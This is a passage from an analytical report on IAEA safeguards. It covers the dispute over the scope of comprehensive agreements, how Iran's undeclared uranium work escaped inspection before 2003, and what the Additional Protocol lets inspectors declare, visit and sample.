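| Better analysis of information about a state | Paragraph 90 | Gives no right to visit |

The Board made a significant change in 1992 when it called on states to give the Agency design information as soon as they decided to build a nuclear plant, instead of 180 days before nuclear material arrived. But the old deadline was part of the Agency's detailed arrangements with each state, and both sides had to agree to change it. Iran did not accept the new rule until February 2003, six months after the disclosure of Natanz.

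Swipe samples made it harder to hide work in or near a declared plant, as North Korea had discovered, but they could not reveal a workshop in a distant city that inspectors had no right to enter. Only the last measure in the table could help the Agency find a site with no link to declared plants. Analysts in Vienna could study scientific papers, news reports, trade data and commercial satellite images without asking the state for anything. But if they found a suspicious building, the Agency still had to request a voluntary visit or a special inspection.

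In March 1995 the Board endorsed the general direction of the programme and stated that the safeguards system should provide for "verification by the Agency of the correctness and completeness of States' declarations". In June it took note of the Director General's plan to carry out the measures that needed no new authority and urged states to cooperate.

The remaining measures included gathering information on research that used no nuclear material and gaining access to places beyond declared sites. States could allow these measures voluntarily, but in 1995 the Secretariat warned the Board that states could also withdraw their permission, and it asked for a more stable arrangement. The Additional Protocol eventually provided one, including a right of complementary access.

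### Two readings of the mandate

The Board's 1995 statement did not settle what the older agreements require. Critics such as the legal scholar Daniel Joyner argue that a comprehensive safeguards agreement only lets the Agency check that a state has not diverted the material it declared. In their view, the Agency needs an Additional Protocol to look for anything else.

The text gives this reading some support. Paragraph 2 obliges the Agency to ensure that safeguards apply to all material, but only "in accordance with the terms of the Agreement", and these terms mostly concern declared plants. Paragraph 28 defines the objective as the timely detection of diversion, and paragraph 30 describes the technical result as a figure for each material balance area. The model never mentions the completeness of a state's declaration. Paragraph 58 uses the words "correct and complete", but about an operator's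 physical inventory.

The Secretariat bases its position on paragraph 2 and the Board's decisions. The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) lists three objectives for every state with a comprehensive agreement, one of which is to detect undeclared nuclear material or activities anywhere in the state. The Secretariat maintains that an Additional Protocol gives inspectors broader access but does not change the scope of the agreement. On this view, Iran's agreement covered undeclared material all along, and the Protocol only gave the Agency better ways to look for it. Most Board members agree.

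The meaning of "subject to safeguards" helps decide between the two readings. Paragraph 62 requires a state's initial report to cover all nuclear material "which is to be subject to safeguards". If that meant only declared material, the state could choose what to report, and even an empty report would comply. The negotiating history also supports the broader reading. *Conceptualisation in the IAEA safeguards system and the formation of safeguards culture*, by Bytchkov and Carlson, reports that the negotiators understood the phrase to include all material in peaceful use, whether or not the state had reported it. Its source is a history that a contractor prepared for the US government in 1984, well before the dispute over Iran.

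The rules on special inspections also fit the broad reading better. Paragraph 77 allows access to locations beyond those open to routine and ad hoc inspectors. It does not limit these locations to other rooms in a declared plant, as a defender of the narrow reading might argue, and in 1993 the Board applied it to two buildings that North Korea had never declared.

The critics have a better argument about the Board's decisions. Iran's safeguards agreement is a treaty between Iran and the Agency, and under paragraph 23 of the model agreement, both parties must consent to any amendment. The Board could not add to Iran's obligations by passing a resolution. The Secretariat told the Board in 1995 that the agreements were bilateral, so the Agency could not interpret them alone and should not read more authority into them than they clearly implied. In a 2006 note quoted by Goldschmidt, the Secretariat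 also acknowledged a change in practice: before 1991, the prevailing view was that a state's nuclear activities before its agreement took effect were irrelevant to the Agency's work, but this changed once the Board endorsed the duty to verify the absence of undeclared material.

But a change in practice does not prove that the duty was new, since the Agency may have neglected it. The text supports the Secretariat on what the agreement covers and the critics on how much access inspectors can demand. A state that hides uranium breaks its agreement, and the Agency is entitled to pursue the matter. Paragraph 2 does not, however, give inspectors a general right of entry. They still have to use the agreement's other procedures, which for an undeclared place normally means a special inspection.

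Goldschmidt reads the Agency's founding Statute as giving inspectors a wider right to go anywhere, see any data and speak to anyone whenever their work requires it. He argues that a safeguards agreement cannot override the Statute, but concedes that the Secretariat has not felt able to use this power. The paper therefore proposes that the Security Council grant inspectors temporary extra rights in any state the Agency has found in non-compliance, which would help only after the Agency had caught the state.

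In Iran's case, the choice between the two readings mattered once the Agency had a building to ask about. At Kalaye, the broad reading gave the Agency grounds to press for access, while the narrow one supported Iran's initial refusal. The Agency could not have located Natanz from either reading.

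## How Iran's hidden work stayed out of the accounts before 2003

In November 2003 the IAEA listed 22 places in Iran that mattered for its inspections. Iran had declared 12 of them only that year, including three that were still just designs. Some of Iran's hidden work used uranium it had never reported, and some used uranium it had written off as lost. Most of this work took place in buildings that inspectors did not know about or had no right to enter. The two plants at Natanz were far larger than any of these buildings, but they held no nuclear material yet, and Iran was mostly within its rights not to tell the IAEA about them.

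### Uranium that Iran did not report

The 1991 shipment from China contained UF6, the gas used in centrifuges; uranium tetrafluoride (UF4), a solid that a plant can turn into either UF6 or uranium metal; and uranium dioxide (UO2), the usual material for reactor fuel. The Agency's thresholds count only the weight of the uranium in each compound, not the fluorine or oxygen.

| Compound | Weight | Share that is uranium | Uranium |
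|---|---|---|---|
| UF6 | 1,005 kg | 67.6% | 680 kg |
| UF4 | 402 kg | 75.8% | 305 kg |
| UO2 | 401.5 kg | 88.1% | 354 kg |
| Total | 1,808.5 kg | | about 1,340 kg |

The shipment was about 13% of a significant quantity of natural uranium, which is 10 tonnes. It contained about 9.5 kilograms of uranium-235, so even a plant that wasted none of it could not have produced a significant quantity of highly enriched uranium, which contains 25 kilograms of uranium-235. In effective kilograms, the unit the agreement uses for several of its limits, the shipment came to 0.13.

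Iran relied on this last figure when it confirmed the shipment in a letter of 26 February 2003. According to the IAEA's June 2003 report, Iran had read Articles 34(c) and 95 of its agreement as exempting imports of up to one effective kilogram from reporting. The Agency replied that Article 95 only adds a duty to give advance notice of larger imports. Advance notice allows inspectors to be present when the state unpacks them. Article 34(c) applies the full accounting procedures to any amount of imported uranium that is pure enough for fuel or enrichment. Iran should therefore have reported the shipment when it arrived and supplied design information for the laboratory that received it.

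The Agency had the much stronger argument. Article 95 adds up shipments from the same country over three months. On Iran's reading, a state could import just under 10 tonnes from one supplier every three months, or almost four significant quantities a year, and never tell the Agency. Iran could have asked the Agency to exempt the 1991 uranium from safeguards, as it had for a smaller import in 1978, but the request would have revealed the shipment. China, as a nuclear-weapon state, had no comprehensive agreement requiring it to report the export, so the Agency could not count on a matching report from China.

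Iran turned 376.6 kilograms of the UF4 into metal in 113 experiments at the Jabr Ibn Hayan laboratories in Tehran. This puzzled the Agency, because neither Iran's light water reactors nor its planned heavy water reactors needed metal fuel. In October 2003 Iran admitted that it had wanted the metal partly for laser enrichment. It used 44 kilograms of the UO2 to test purification equipment and make fuel pellets. Almost all the UF6 stayed in its cylinder. A state can learn how to process uranium with far less than it needs for a bomb, and in June 2003 the Agency wrote that the quantities were not large but were "not insignificant" for research and development.

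In 1982 Iran made a much larger import, 531 tonnes of uranium concentrate containing roughly 450 tonnes of uranium (45 significant quantities), but it did not tell the Agency until 1990. Concentrate is not pure enough for the full safeguards procedures to apply. Paragraph 34(b) of the model agreement requires a state to report such imports but sets no deadline, and the Agency did not list the delay among Iran's failures. It did list Iran's failure to report 50 kilograms of uranium metal imported in 1993 for its laser programme.

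### Losses that Iran invented

The Agency already knew about other uranium. In 1977 Iran imported 70 kilograms of compounds of depleted uranium, which is left over from enrichment and contains less uranium-235 than natural uranium. The Agency exempted the compounds from safeguards the following year. Between 1981 and 1993 Iran processed them, together with a little of the 1982 concentrate, in two undeclared laboratories at Isfahan. Iran disclosed these laboratories in 1993, when the head of the Agency's safeguards department visited, but did not formally report them until 1998, after what the Agency called lengthy discussions. It then also declared how much uranium it had lost there.

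| Material | Processed | Declared lost in 1998 | What Iran later admitted doing with part of the "loss" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depleted uranium oxide (U3O8) | 20 kg | 5.2 kg (26%) | Used it to make UF4 |
| Depleted uranium dioxide (UO2) | 50 kg | 13.1 kg (26%) | Made about 6.9 kg into targets for the Tehran reactor, and used more to make UF4 |
| Natural uranium concentrate (U3O8) | 85 kg | 45 kg (53%) | Made 12.2 kg of UO2 and used it to make UF4 |

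A declared loss reduces the recorded inventory, just as a shipment out does. If a laboratory starts with 50 kilograms and reports a loss of 13.1, its books show 36.9 kilograms. Inspectors who then find 36.9 kilograms calculate that all the material is accounted for. Without the reported loss, they would have found about a quarter of it missing. The model agreement treats waste and accidental losses as ordinary inventory changes, and some of the losses Iran declared may have been genuine.

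Losses of a quarter or a half are high, but the experiments were by then at least five years old, so inspectors could no longer measure the waste as it was produced. The three losses together contained about 54 kilograms of uranium, or roughly half a percent of a significant quantity. An organisation that sets its priorities by significant quantities would not have given them high priority. Iran broke its agreement by declaring false losses, and the deception lasted five years.

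The concealment failed because Iran had mixed two kinds of uranium. In July 2003 the Agency analyzed waste from the experiments with the 1991 shipment, which was all natural uranium, and found depleted UF4 as well, a material missing from Iran's declared inventory. Iran had insisted since February that it had never made UF4, even on a laboratory scale. On 19 August it acknowledged that it had, using depleted uranium that it had declared lost. By 9 October it had admitted to making kilogram quantities of practically every material important to conversion, the chemical processing that turns concentrate into UF6 and other compounds.

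Depleted uranium was not necessarily a sign of hidden work. The Agency also found particles of it in shielded chambers at the Tehran reactor and at a nearby isotope laboratory. Iran suggested that they came from the shielding of imported containers, which can contain depleted uranium. According to the IAEA's August 2003 report, inspectors compared the particles with samples from the countries that supplied the containers and concluded that Iran could be right.

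Iran gave a similar explanation for some missing UF6. When inspectors weighed the cylinders from the 1991 shipment in March 2003, 1.9 kilograms were missing from the two small ones. Iran blamed leaking valves and a storage room where summer temperatures reached 55°C. The Agency did not find this technically convincing. In October Iran admitted that it had fed the gas into centrifuges at the Kalaye Electric workshop between 1999 and 2002. The missing gas contained about 9 grams of uranium-235, and Iran said it had enriched uranium to no more than 1.2%. No material balance designed to detect the loss of a bomb's worth of uranium would have detected so small a loss. Inspectors found it by weighing individual cylinders after Iran had admitted to the shipment.

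### Laboratories next to an inspected reactor

Much of the undeclared work took place at the Tehran Nuclear Research Centre, which inspectors already visited because of its research reactor. Iran made uranium metal there, tested lasers for enrichment, separated plutonium and carried out its first centrifuge tests. As at Tuwaitha in Iraq, routine inspectors had no right to look round the neighbouring buildings. Wider access would probably have helped more there than anywhere else in Iran, although inspectors might not have recognised a few small laboratory experiments.

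Iran even used the inspected reactor for its plutonium work. It pressed depleted UO2 into pellets at Isfahan, put them in capsules and irradiated them in the reactor, typically for two weeks. It irradiated about 7 kilograms, dissolved 3 of them and separated the plutonium in three shielded glove boxes (sealed cabinets with gloves built into the walls). These experiments ran from 1988 to 1993, according to the IAEA's November 2004 report. Iran at first estimated that it had produced micrograms of plutonium, but in May 2004 it accepted the Agency's figure of about 100 milligrams. The Agency's threshold of 8 kilograms is 80,000 times that amount.

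Iran had to report the irradiated uranium and the plutonium, whatever the amount, and update the design information for the reactor. It did neither. The uranium in the capsules was not part of the reactor's fuel, so inspectors who counted the fuel would have found nothing missing. They might have learned more from the reactor's operating records, which they had a right to examine. In September 2003 the Agency noticed in these records that Iran had also irradiated bismuth between 1989 and 1993. This produces polonium-210, which can power small batteries or help to start the chain reaction in some nuclear weapons. Iran did not have to declare the bismuth, because it is not nuclear material. But the entries were at least ten years old by then, and an inspector who had read them earlier might have asked what else Iran had put in the reactor.

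Iran ran a separate programme to enrich uranium with lasers. In the method it pursued furthest, an electron beam turns uranium metal into vapour, and lasers tuned to uranium-235 give those atoms an electric charge so the equipment can collect them. Under a 1991 contract, a foreign supplier set up two laboratories at the Tehran centre, one to study the light that uranium absorbs and one to enrich it in milligram amounts. The supplier was to show that the equipment could reach 3% uranium-235. The foreign laboratory involved later reported a best average result of 8%, with a peak of 13%. After the foreign scientists left in 1994, Iran had continuous technical problems, and its notebooks tended to confirm that it had no further success.

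In October 2002, two months after Natanz was exposed, Iran moved this equipment to Lashkar Ab'ad and continued the experiments there until January 2003. It dismantled everything in May, the same month the Agency first asked about the site. When inspectors arrived in August, they saw people making and testing lasers but no enrichment. Iran did not let them take samples until October, and at the end of that month it showed them the uranium and the dismantled equipment at Karaj, another site.

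Agency experts judged that the system Iran ordered for Lashkar Ab'ad could have produced highly enriched uranium. The equipment that arrived could have produced only gram quantities, because the supplier failed to get export licences for the rest. Export officials had done more to limit this plant than inspectors, who did not know it existed. Iran broke its safeguards agreement by not reporting the uranium metal and not declaring the laboratories. The agreement treats any isotope separation plant as a facility, so the laboratories' small size did not exempt them.

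Iran decided to develop centrifuges in 1985 and obtained drawings and sample parts from a clandestine supply network in 1987. It tested machines at the Tehran centre from 1988 and moved the work to the Kalaye workshop in 1995. In the mid-1990s the network delivered parts for 500 centrifuges. Iran did not have to report any of these purchases or mechanical tests, because centrifuges are not nuclear material. But once it fed UF6 into a centrifuge in 1999, it had to report the use of the gas, the enriched and depleted uranium that resulted, and the workshop.

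### Plants that did not yet hold uranium

Iran began to build both centrifuge plants at Natanz in 2001. The safeguards agreement leaves the deadline for telling the Agency about a new plant to the Subsidiary Arrangements, the detailed rules that each state works out with the Agency. National legislatures do not have to ratify these rules (Carnegie Endowment, 2009). Under Code 3.1 of the 1976 version, a state had to report a new facility "normally no later than 180 days before" it was due to receive nuclear material.

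The dates at Natanz show how much time this gave a builder. Iran put UF6 into the first centrifuge at the pilot plant on 25 June 2003. The date 180 days earlier was 27 December 2002, eight weeks before Iran declared the plant to the visiting Director General, so Iran may have been slightly late. The Agency did not list this as a failure, though, and the word "normally" left some room. Iran declared the commercial plant early. It planned to install the first centrifuges there at the beginning of 2005 and had set no date for bringing in uranium. Under the old code, it could have waited until at least the middle of 2004 to declare this plant.

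Article 42 leaves the time limits for new plants to the Subsidiary Arrangements, where Iran had agreed to the 180-day rule. A stricter reader could still argue that Iran broke the agreement, because the same article calls for design information "as early as possible" before nuclear material arrives. The Carnegie Endowment writes that the Agency wanted to change the 180-day rule because it did not give inspectors enough time to plan and prepare. That problem concerns plants that a state means to declare. A state with a plant to hide can ignore either deadline, but under the 1992 version, which Iran accepted only after the exposure of Natanz, it breaks the rules as soon as it decides to build and does not tell the Agency.

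Another plant might have made the Agency suspicious earlier. In July 2000, about a year after construction began, Iran supplied design information for a large uranium conversion plant at Isfahan. It was to produce 200 tonnes of UF6 a year, containing about 135 tonnes of uranium. Iran had no declared enrichment plant and told the Agency that it would have the UF6 enriched abroad. It did not acknowledge that it meant to do this at home until after it had declared Natanz. An analyst in 2000 could reasonably have wondered whether Iran was planning its own enrichment plant, but nothing about the conversion plant indicated where that might be.

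Iran's safeguards agreement did not cover the heavy water plant at Arak. When Iran confirmed the plant in February 2003, it said it might export heavy water. In May it told the Agency that it also intended to build a heavy water reactor at Arak. The reactor would initially need 80 to 90 tonnes of heavy water, about ten years' output from the plant's first production line. Iran had to declare the reactor, and did so before construction started. The Agency counted neither the plant nor the reactor among Iran's breaches.

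### Eight months at the Kalaye workshop

The Agency knew Kalaye's address by February 2003 but took until October to establish what had happened there. Iran assured the Agency that it had made centrifuge parts at the site but had never used nuclear material there, and argued that only an Additional Protocol would oblige it to allow a visit and sampling. According to a paper from the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, Iranian officials applied this argument more widely, maintaining that the Agency could only verify the material and facilities Iran had declared.

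Even on this narrow view of the Agency's powers, Iran's refusal depended on its claim that there had been no uranium in the workshop, which inspectors could not test without going in. On their first visit, in March, Iran kept one building closed, saying it was a storeroom and nobody had the keys. It opened the building in May but still allowed no samples. In June the Board took note of the Director General's appeal for sampling, and in July Iran turned down another request, saying it wanted to propose a comprehensive solution to all the enrichment questions.

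By the time inspectors took samples, between 9 and 12 August, workers had renovated one of the buildings. Iran said it was turning the storeroom into a laboratory for testing materials. The IAEA later concluded that Iran had removed the equipment and renovated the building to keep inspectors from detecting the uranium it had used there. The delay did lasting damage to the investigation, because inspectors never saw the equipment in place and could not take samples around it.

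The renovation did not remove every trace of uranium. On 16 September the Agency told Iran that it had found particles of low-enriched and highly enriched uranium that matched nothing in the declared inventory. It had already found highly enriched particles at Natanz, in samples taken before Iran put any uranium into that plant. Further samples from Kalaye contained particles enriched to about 36%, mostly in one room, and some to about 54%. Iran said that the particles had arrived on imported centrifuge parts.

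To attribute the contamination to imported parts, Iran had to abandon its claim that the programme was its own work, begun in 1997 and based on published information. In August 2003 it acknowledged the foreign parts and drawings and moved the starting date back to 1985. The IAEA took about 300 samples at centrifuge-related sites and judged in November 2004 that the results tended, on balance, to support a foreign origin for much of the contamination. In 2005 another country sent the Agency some centrifuge parts for comparison. A September 2005 report, reproduced in Kofi Annan's *Letter dated 6 February 2006 from the Secretary-General* (2006), states that swipes from these parts supported Iran's account of most of the highly enriched particles.

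The samples had therefore shown that Iran's declarations were incomplete, but not that it had made highly enriched uranium. They also did not prove on their own that Iran had tested centrifuges with UF6 at Kalaye, since contaminated parts could have left enriched particles in a workshop that never handled the gas. But the Agency's centrifuge experts, after visiting Iran in June, judged that no one could have reached the level of technology at Natanz through published papers and computer simulations without testing the machines with UF6.

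On 12 September the Board added political pressure to the technical evidence by giving Iran until the end of October to correct its failures and cooperate fully. In early October, Iran was still telling inspectors that it had scrapped all the centrifuges from Kalaye. It admitted to the tests with UF6 in a letter of 21 October, and at the end of the month it showed inspectors the centrifuges, which it had been keeping elsewhere in Tehran.

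The particles, the missing gas and the experts' opinion all supported the same conclusion, and the deadline was ten days away, so it is hard to say which of these pressures mattered most. All of them came after someone had directed the Agency to Kalaye. The IAEA attributed that lead to open sources, while the Hudson Institute thought it had apparently come from the intelligence of one or more member states. Stronger access rights could have prevented the six-month delay between the first request and the samples, and perhaps preserved the evidence that Iran removed in the meantime, but inspectors would still have needed a lead to find the site.

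### The findings of November 2003

The IAEA reported that by November Iran had acknowledged 18 years of centrifuge work and 12 years of laser work, and had admitted making small amounts of low-enriched uranium by both methods. Iran had also failed to report many other activities with nuclear material, including the plutonium separation. The IAEA found that Iran had breached its agreement in how it reported nuclear material and by not declaring where it had stored and processed this material. It also found that Iran had failed to cooperate, because it had concealed its activities on many occasions.

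Iran's centrifuge work was in breach for less than the full 18 years. By Iran's account, it put no uranium into a centrifuge until 1999, so for the first 14 years it could develop the machines without reporting them. Iran had failed to report its UF6 since 1991, but the gas was in storage for most of the 1990s. The 12 years of laser work are also counted from the 1991 contract, two years before the uranium metal arrived. Because the inspection system was built around nuclear material, much of this early work would have fallen outside it even if inspectors had known about it.

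The Agency also wrote that there was "no evidence" to date that the undeclared material and activities were related to a nuclear weapons programme. Inspectors had spent most of the year on laboratories and workshops of Iran's civilian atomic energy organisation, and had only just received Iran's new account of its past. In the same paragraph, the Agency warned that, given Iran's record of concealment, it would need some time before it could conclude that the programme was exclusively peaceful. It considered an Additional Protocol and full openness from Iran indispensable for reaching that conclusion.

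On 26 November the IAEA Board adopted a resolution that "strongly deplores" Iran's past failures and breaches. The Board welcomed Iran's new cooperation and did not refer the case to the Security Council, but decided to meet immediately if any further serious failures were found. Mohamed ElBaradei, the Agency's Director General, called this a "very serious and ominous message", according to PBS NewsHour's *IAEA Censures Iran for Secret Nuclear Efforts* (2003). Iran called the resolution proof of its innocence, although the Board had asked the Agency to check whether Iran's latest declarations were correct and complete.

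## What the Additional Protocol lets inspectors learn and visit

The Additional Protocol can help inspectors work out where to look and give them wider access. In November 2003, the IAEA considered it indispensable in Iran. Its terms are in the IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (1997), known as INFCIRC/540, which grew out of Programme 93+2. A state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement that adopts the Protocol must accept all its measures, and if the Protocol conflicts with the agreement, the Protocol prevails. According to the *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, 144 states had a Protocol in force at the end of 2025. Iran was one of 12 that had signed one but not brought it into force.

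### A longer declaration

A state must submit its first declaration within 180 days of the Protocol's entry into force and update most of it by 15 May each year. Much of the declaration covers work that uses no nuclear material and so never appears in the material accounts.

The state has to describe and locate fuel-cycle research that it funds, authorises or controls, even if no uranium is involved. This covers development work on enrichment, reprocessing, reactors and fuel, but not basic science. For private research, the duty applies only to enrichment, reprocessing and the treatment of certain waste, and the state need only make "every reasonable effort" to provide the information. Analysts can compare the list with scientific papers. If engineers at a state institute publish work on centrifuge rotors and the declaration lists no centrifuge research, the Agency can ask the state about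 the omission. The safeguards agreement did not oblige Iran to report its first 14 years of centrifuge development, but this requirement would have covered that work.

For each nuclear site, the state supplies a map and describes the use of every building. Inspectors can check the map against satellite images and what they see on their way to the reactor. A map of the Tehran Nuclear Research Centre would have had to include the buildings where Iran made uranium metal and tested lasers. However, the state draws the site's boundary. It must include service buildings such as waste stores, but it could try to draw the line so that a laboratory it would rather not declare falls just outside. The Agency can ask about any place outside the boundary that it thinks is connected with the site.

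The state must also describe the scale of 15 kinds of manufacturing and construction, including making centrifuge rotor tubes, assembling centrifuges, producing heavy water and building hot cells (shielded rooms for handling highly radioactive material by remote control). Suppose a workshop can make 200 rotor tubes a month, or 2,400 a year, and each centrifuge needs one. The declared enrichment plant installs 1,000 new machines that year and keeps 300 spare tubes, which leaves capacity for another 1,100. The workshop may have run below capacity or scrapped many tubes, but 1,100 would also be enough for a hidden plant the size of the pilot plant at Natanz.

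Hirsch (2004), in *The IAEA Additional Protocol*, concludes that Iran would have had to declare the Kalaye workshop if the Protocol had been in force there. For centrifuges, the Protocol's manufacturing list covers only making rotor tubes and assembling the machines. But Iran tested whole machines at Kalaye, and it would have had to declare the research in any case.

The state reports the locations and capacities of its uranium mines and ore concentration plants, along with total national production. It also reports large stocks of uranium that is still too impure for the full accounting rules. Iraq would have had to report its secret output at Al Qaim under these provisions, but before 1991 it had no legal duty to disclose it. The Agency can compare production with exports and deliveries to conversion plants, but only roughly, because the Protocol does not require detailed accounts at this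 stage. A gap of a few tonnes may mean very little.

Governments' reports on exports of listed equipment give the Agency a second account to compare with the importing state's, but the comparison can take months. Suppose a company ships rotor tubes on 2 January. Its government has until 30 May, 60 days after the end of the quarter, to report the quantity and where the buyer intends to use them. If the Agency asks the importing state that day to confirm the report, the answer is due by 29 July. The Agency may not notice that the two accounts differ until almost seven months after the shipment.

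Importing states do not have to report such purchases unless the Agency asks. Rosenthal and colleagues write that the Secretariat had suggested verifying certain imports, but the proposal was dropped before the final negotiations. The system also depends on the exporting government having a Protocol and knowing about the sale. Iran bought its centrifuge parts from a clandestine network, so there may have been no government report to compare.

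Finally, the state submits its general ten-year plans for the fuel cycle once the responsible authorities have approved them. The Agency can check whether these plans are consistent with each other. In such a plan, Iran would have formally declared in 2000 its claim that its UF6 would be enriched abroad.

The Agency compares all this with inspection results, commercial satellite images and trade information, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). A dishonest state can still leave things out, but under the Protocol this means making a false declaration and keeping it consistent with everything else the Agency might learn. Under a safeguards agreement alone, the state could often stay silent without breaking any rule.

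### Where inspectors may go

Articles 4 to 9 of the Protocol set out the rules for complementary access. They place the strictest demands on the state at locations closely connected to nuclear material.

| Type of place | Permitted purpose | Minimum notice | Permitted activities | What the state may offer instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any place on a declared nuclear site | To make sure there is no undeclared material or activity | 24 hours; 2 hours, or exceptionally less, during an inspection or design visit there | Looking around, environmental samples, radiation measurements, seals | Nothing |
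| Declared mines, concentration plants and locations of impure or exempted uranium or certain waste | The same | 24 hours | Looking around, counting and sampling material, environmental samples, radiation measurements, relevant records | Nothing |
| Decommissioned plants | To confirm that they are out of use | 24 hours; 2 hours if on a site that inspectors are already visiting | The same as on a declared site | Nothing |
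| Other declared locations, such as centrifuge workshops and research laboratories | To resolve a question or inconsistency about the declaration | 24 hours | Looking around, environmental samples, radiation measurements, production and shipping records | Other means, if it is unable to give access |
| Any other location the Agency specifies | The same | 24 hours | Environmental samples first; looking around and radiation measurements if the results leave the question open | Neighbouring locations or other means, if it is unable to give access |
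| A set of locations across a wide area | To look for signs of undeclared material or activities | None set; the Board must first approve the method and procedures | Environmental samples | Alternative locations, if it is unable to give access |

Inspectors at a declared site, such as a reactor, can ask to see a neighbouring building there with two hours' notice, and they need no particular suspicion to do so. Hirsch explains that this rule came out of the experience at Tuwaitha in Iraq. It would also have applied to the Tehran centre. Two hours may be long enough to lock away a document, but probably not to dismantle a laser laboratory and clean the floor.

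To visit a workshop elsewhere, the Agency needs a question about the state's declaration, and the state may be able to refuse if it is "unable" to provide access. The reason would usually be that the workshop is privately owned. Hirsch writes that the drafters meant the exception to apply only if access conflicted with a fundamental law such as the state's constitution. In the United States, for example, inspectors might need a court warrant if an owner refused to let them in. But the Protocol does not define "unable", so a state that wanted to delay inspectors would have some room to argue.

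The Protocol gives inspectors access to "any location specified by the Agency", with limits. Kerr and Nikitin point out that both the safeguards agreement and the Protocol allow access to military facilities. But the Agency must name the location and connect it with a question about the declaration, and at first its inspectors may only take samples there. If the state says it cannot let them in, it must try to satisfy the Agency at neighbouring locations or in some other way. Hirsch notes that a government could hardly claim privacy for every neighbouring plot as well, and samples taken nearby may be good enough.

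The Protocol also changes some rules on visas and the approval of inspectors. States must issue inspectors with visas for repeated visits, valid for at least a year, because 24 hours' notice is of little use to an inspector who has to wait a month for a visa. States also have three months to reject a proposed inspector, after which the Agency can treat the person as accepted.

### What managed access hides

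A state can ask for managed access, which limits what inspectors see during a visit. Article 7 allows it for three reasons: to prevent the spread of information useful for making weapons, to meet safety or security requirements, and to protect commercial secrets. In Hirsch's examples, staff cover a machine with a sheet or turn off computer screens. In exceptional cases, the American arrangements with the Agency allow only individual inspectors, not the whole team, into certain parts of a location.

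These restrictions must not prevent the Agency from obtaining credible assurance that the place contains no undeclared nuclear material or activities. A rotor manufacturer could therefore hide its machine settings, but it could not use commercial secrecy to close off the whole hall. The state and the Agency may disagree about what can be restricted. A state can identify sensitive places in its declaration, which lets the two sides discuss some of these disagreements before inspectors arrive.

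### One request, from a lead to a question

In a hypothetical state with the Additional Protocol in force, IAEA analysts find trade records showing that a company missing from the state's declaration has bought vacuum pumps and high-strength steel, both useful for centrifuges. Satellite images show that the company uses a warehouse outside a provincial town. The pumps and steel have many innocent uses, but the declaration may be incomplete.

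The Agency first gives the state a chance to explain. It can request access without waiting for the explanation if the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit, for example by giving the company time to clear the building. Here the government replies that the company makes food-packaging machines. The Agency is not convinced and sends a written request to visit the warehouse, with its reasons and a list of what the inspectors will do. The inspectors arrive at least 24 hours later, during working hours, and officials may accompany them as long as this does not delay their work.

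The inspectors wipe cloths over floors, benches and ventilation ducts and take some soil from outside. At this stage the Protocol does not give them a right to inspect the site visually, although they inevitably see some of it while taking samples. They also have no right to read the company's delivery records, which they could do at a declared workshop.

The samples go to laboratories that look for tiny particles of uranium. According to the IAEA, its network includes 26 laboratories in 13 countries and the European Commission. A particle of uranium dioxide a thousandth of a millimetre across contains about 13 billion uranium atoms. About 92 million of these would be uranium-235 if the uranium were natural, compared with about 580 million if it were enriched to 4.5%. Laboratories can measure this difference in a single particle, so inspectors may find evidence of enrichment in a workshop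 long after the owner has removed the machines.

The owner might blame enriched particles on second-hand equipment, as happened at Kalaye. Laboratories are developing ways to date individual particles, which could help test that explanation, for instance by showing that the uranium is younger than the equipment that supposedly brought it.

The Agency must tell the state what its inspectors did within 60 days of the visit, and report the results of its inquiry within 30 days of establishing them. If the laboratory has found enriched uranium, the Agency asks the state where it came from and must give it a chance to answer before drawing a conclusion. If questions remain, inspectors can now look around the warehouse and measure radiation there.

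A clean result would not fully clear the company, because the warehouse might contain centrifuge parts that had never touched uranium and so left no enriched particles. The Agency could then argue that the samples had not resolved its question and ask to look around. Kerr and Nikitin write that if the state refuses, the Director General can call for a special inspection. The Agency would then be relying on the same procedure that failed to get inspectors into two buildings in North Korea.

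The method has worked in Iran. In 2019 and 2020, after a dispute over access, inspectors took samples at undeclared places there and found man-made uranium particles at three of them (Grossi, in *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors*).

### How the Agency reaches the broader conclusion

The Agency can draw the broader conclusion only if it has found no sign that the state diverted declared material and no sign of undeclared nuclear material or activities anywhere in the country. A group of staff evaluates each state using the state's declarations, inspection results, samples from complementary access and information from other sources.

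For states that already have the broader conclusion, the group also works out how each could obtain material for a weapon. The IAEA says it sorts these routes by how long they would take: up to two years, two to five years, or longer. Shorter routes and those with more sensitive material get more inspection. Some routes depend on undeclared plants that may not exist, so experts from member states helped the Agency define a model plant of this kind with standard processing times. The staff then set targets for detecting each step, and look for hidden steps mainly through complementary access and research at headquarters. By mid-2025 the Agency had applied its revised version of this method to 45 states.

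It is hard to know how well such targets match reality. The Agency can test its scales against known weights, but it cannot measure how often its analysts miss hidden plants, because it has no list of the ones they missed. It is therefore uncertain how much the broader conclusion should reassure other governments.

Without a Protocol, the IAEA does not draw this conclusion even for a state that nobody suspects, because it lacks the longer declaration to compare with other information and the right to follow up at short notice. It was already telling governments in 2002 that it needed a Protocol to give assurance about undeclared material.

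Having a Protocol in force is not enough for the broader conclusion either. For 2024, the IAEA drew that conclusion for 75 of the 137 states with both a comprehensive agreement and a Protocol. For another 61, it was still evaluating whether there was undeclared material, so it could vouch only for what they had declared. It reached the same limited finding for 31 states without a Protocol. The number of states with the broader conclusion has grown slowly, from 72 for 2021 to 75 for 2024. It was still 75 for 2025, with 63 evaluations open, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)*.

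A state can also lose the broader conclusion without having done anything wrong. The European Union noted that the Agency had again been unable to draw it for Ukraine, because conditions outside Ukraine's control prevented inspectors from verifying some declared material. The Agency found nothing there that raised a proliferation concern. But the conclusion still depends on verifying declared material, and searching elsewhere cannot make up for material that inspectors cannot reach.

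### A search tool or a way to test leads

Hirsch describes the Protocol as an attempt to turn inspectors "from accountants to detectives" and expects it to greatly increase the odds of catching a secret programme. There are good reasons for this view. Inspectors can choose buildings on a declared site without waiting for a tip, and the longer declaration can produce leads, like the unexplained rotor tubes. The Protocol also makes a secret programme harder to hide, because the state has to keep it away from every site, supplier and research institute that the Agency might check.

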